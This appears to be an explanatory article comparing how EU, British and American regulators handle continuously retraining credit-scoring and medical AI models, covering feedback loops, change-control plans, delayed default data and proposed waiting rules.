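The EU AI Act is binding law. Under the Act, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score is high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Breaking the main duties for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027.

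Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Selective labels can create such a loop in credit scoring, because wrongly declined applicants have no repayment outcomes that could correct the next version.

How the article applies to delayed feedback is less clear. The spiral described earlier, in which a system counts open loans as good and so approves more of the same borrowers, seems to fit the definition because the system's errors shape its next inputs. A system that simply takes a year to respond to a recession fits less well. The article does not set a waiting period for developers in either case.

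Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release and again after a "substantial modification". For credit scoring, the company that provides the system carries out this assessment itself. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documents don't count as substantial.

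A lender can set limits on model changes in advance and still be unable to tell, when it updates the model, whether the update meets them. Suppose its documented plan allows weekly retraining, a cut-off between 13% and 15% and a 12-month default rate of up to 6%. The lender can check the first two limits as soon as an update goes live, but it can't check the third for a year. If it lends $50m a month, it will have made $600m of loans before it knows whether the first update was within the limits.

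The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which should eventually reveal defaults, but the provider can keep updating the system before then. A system already in use before the new duties apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, and it may be hard to say when a model that constantly retrains has reached that point.

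### Dynamic recalibration in Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its approach to model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so many smaller lenders fall outside it.

The regulator expects these banks to rank their models by importance and complexity, have independent staff validate them, monitor their performance against set limits, and make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. These are expectations rather than detailed rules, but unlike the American agencies, the regulator hasn't promised not to criticise banks that ignore them.

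Under dynamic recalibration, a model resets its own parameters as new data arrive. A bank applying the British approach has to decide which of these adjustments are routine and which need validation. Small adjustments can also add up. If a model lowers its predicted risks by 1% of their value every week, they are about a third lower after 39 weeks, so the bank needs a limit on the total change since the last validated version.

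Such a limit still depends on the model's predictions, which the bank can see immediately. If borrowers get riskier but the predictions stay the same, the limit won't show the added risk until the defaults arrive.

### How American regulators approve changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more formal method. In 2022 Congress allowed medical device makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device, and the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

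In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it wants to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It will usually need to apply again for a change that departs from the plan.

The FDA's approach resembles Article 43 of the EU AI Act, except that the FDA reviews the plan, while a lender in the EU assesses its own plan. American banks don't need permission to change an ordinary consumer credit model.

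The method works well when a manufacturer can test an update before releasing it. Software that detects tumours, for example, can be tested on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. A lender can use matured loans in much the same way, but its plan would also need a small live trial because of selective labels and changes in the economy.

An FDA-style plan could also include the waiting period that is missing elsewhere. The lender might promise not to loosen its cut-off again until loans made after the last loosening were 12 months old. The regulator could read that promise before the first loan and hold the lender to it. However, the FDA doesn't require such a wait for every device update, so adopting its method wouldn't guarantee a waiting rule.

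### Would stricter rules help?

The first argument for light rules is that they cost banks less to follow. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and match examinations to each bank's risk. A small bank with one simple scorecard gains little from procedures meant for a large bank with hundreds of models. Detailed rules could also become outdated quickly, which is one reason the OCC calls its AI framework a living document.

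A law requiring lenders to wait for matured outcomes before every model update could do real damage. In the earlier recession example, a lender that responded after two months instead of nine avoided up to $10.5m of losses. Under such a law, the lender would have had to keep making loans that it had good reason to think were bad.

The main argument for stricter rules is that a platform paid at origination can profit from an update that causes losses for others. Supervisors have also warned about giving AI more autonomy. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said that weak controls become much more dangerous as AI moves from informing people's decisions to acting for them. The ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that he wanted banks to establish controls and clear accountability before each increase in autonomy.

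*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that the April guidance leaves bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's later framework gives them more guidance but still sets no fixed standard. Dropping the 2011 passage on long horizons also seems hard to justify on grounds of cost, since the passage was short, allowed for early indicators and addressed a problem that automated lenders have.

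As a compromise, regulators could make lenders wait before loosening their approval criteria but let them tighten at any time. This rule is easy to apply to a cut-off but difficult to apply to a model. An updated model might approve the same share of applicants but replace a tenth of those approved with different people. The regulator would have to judge whether the new group was riskier before anyone knew.

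Even a workable waiting rule wouldn't limit the damage from a single bad update, which could stay in place for months before its first results arrived. A regulator would also have to cap each lender's lending under a new version until those results came in.
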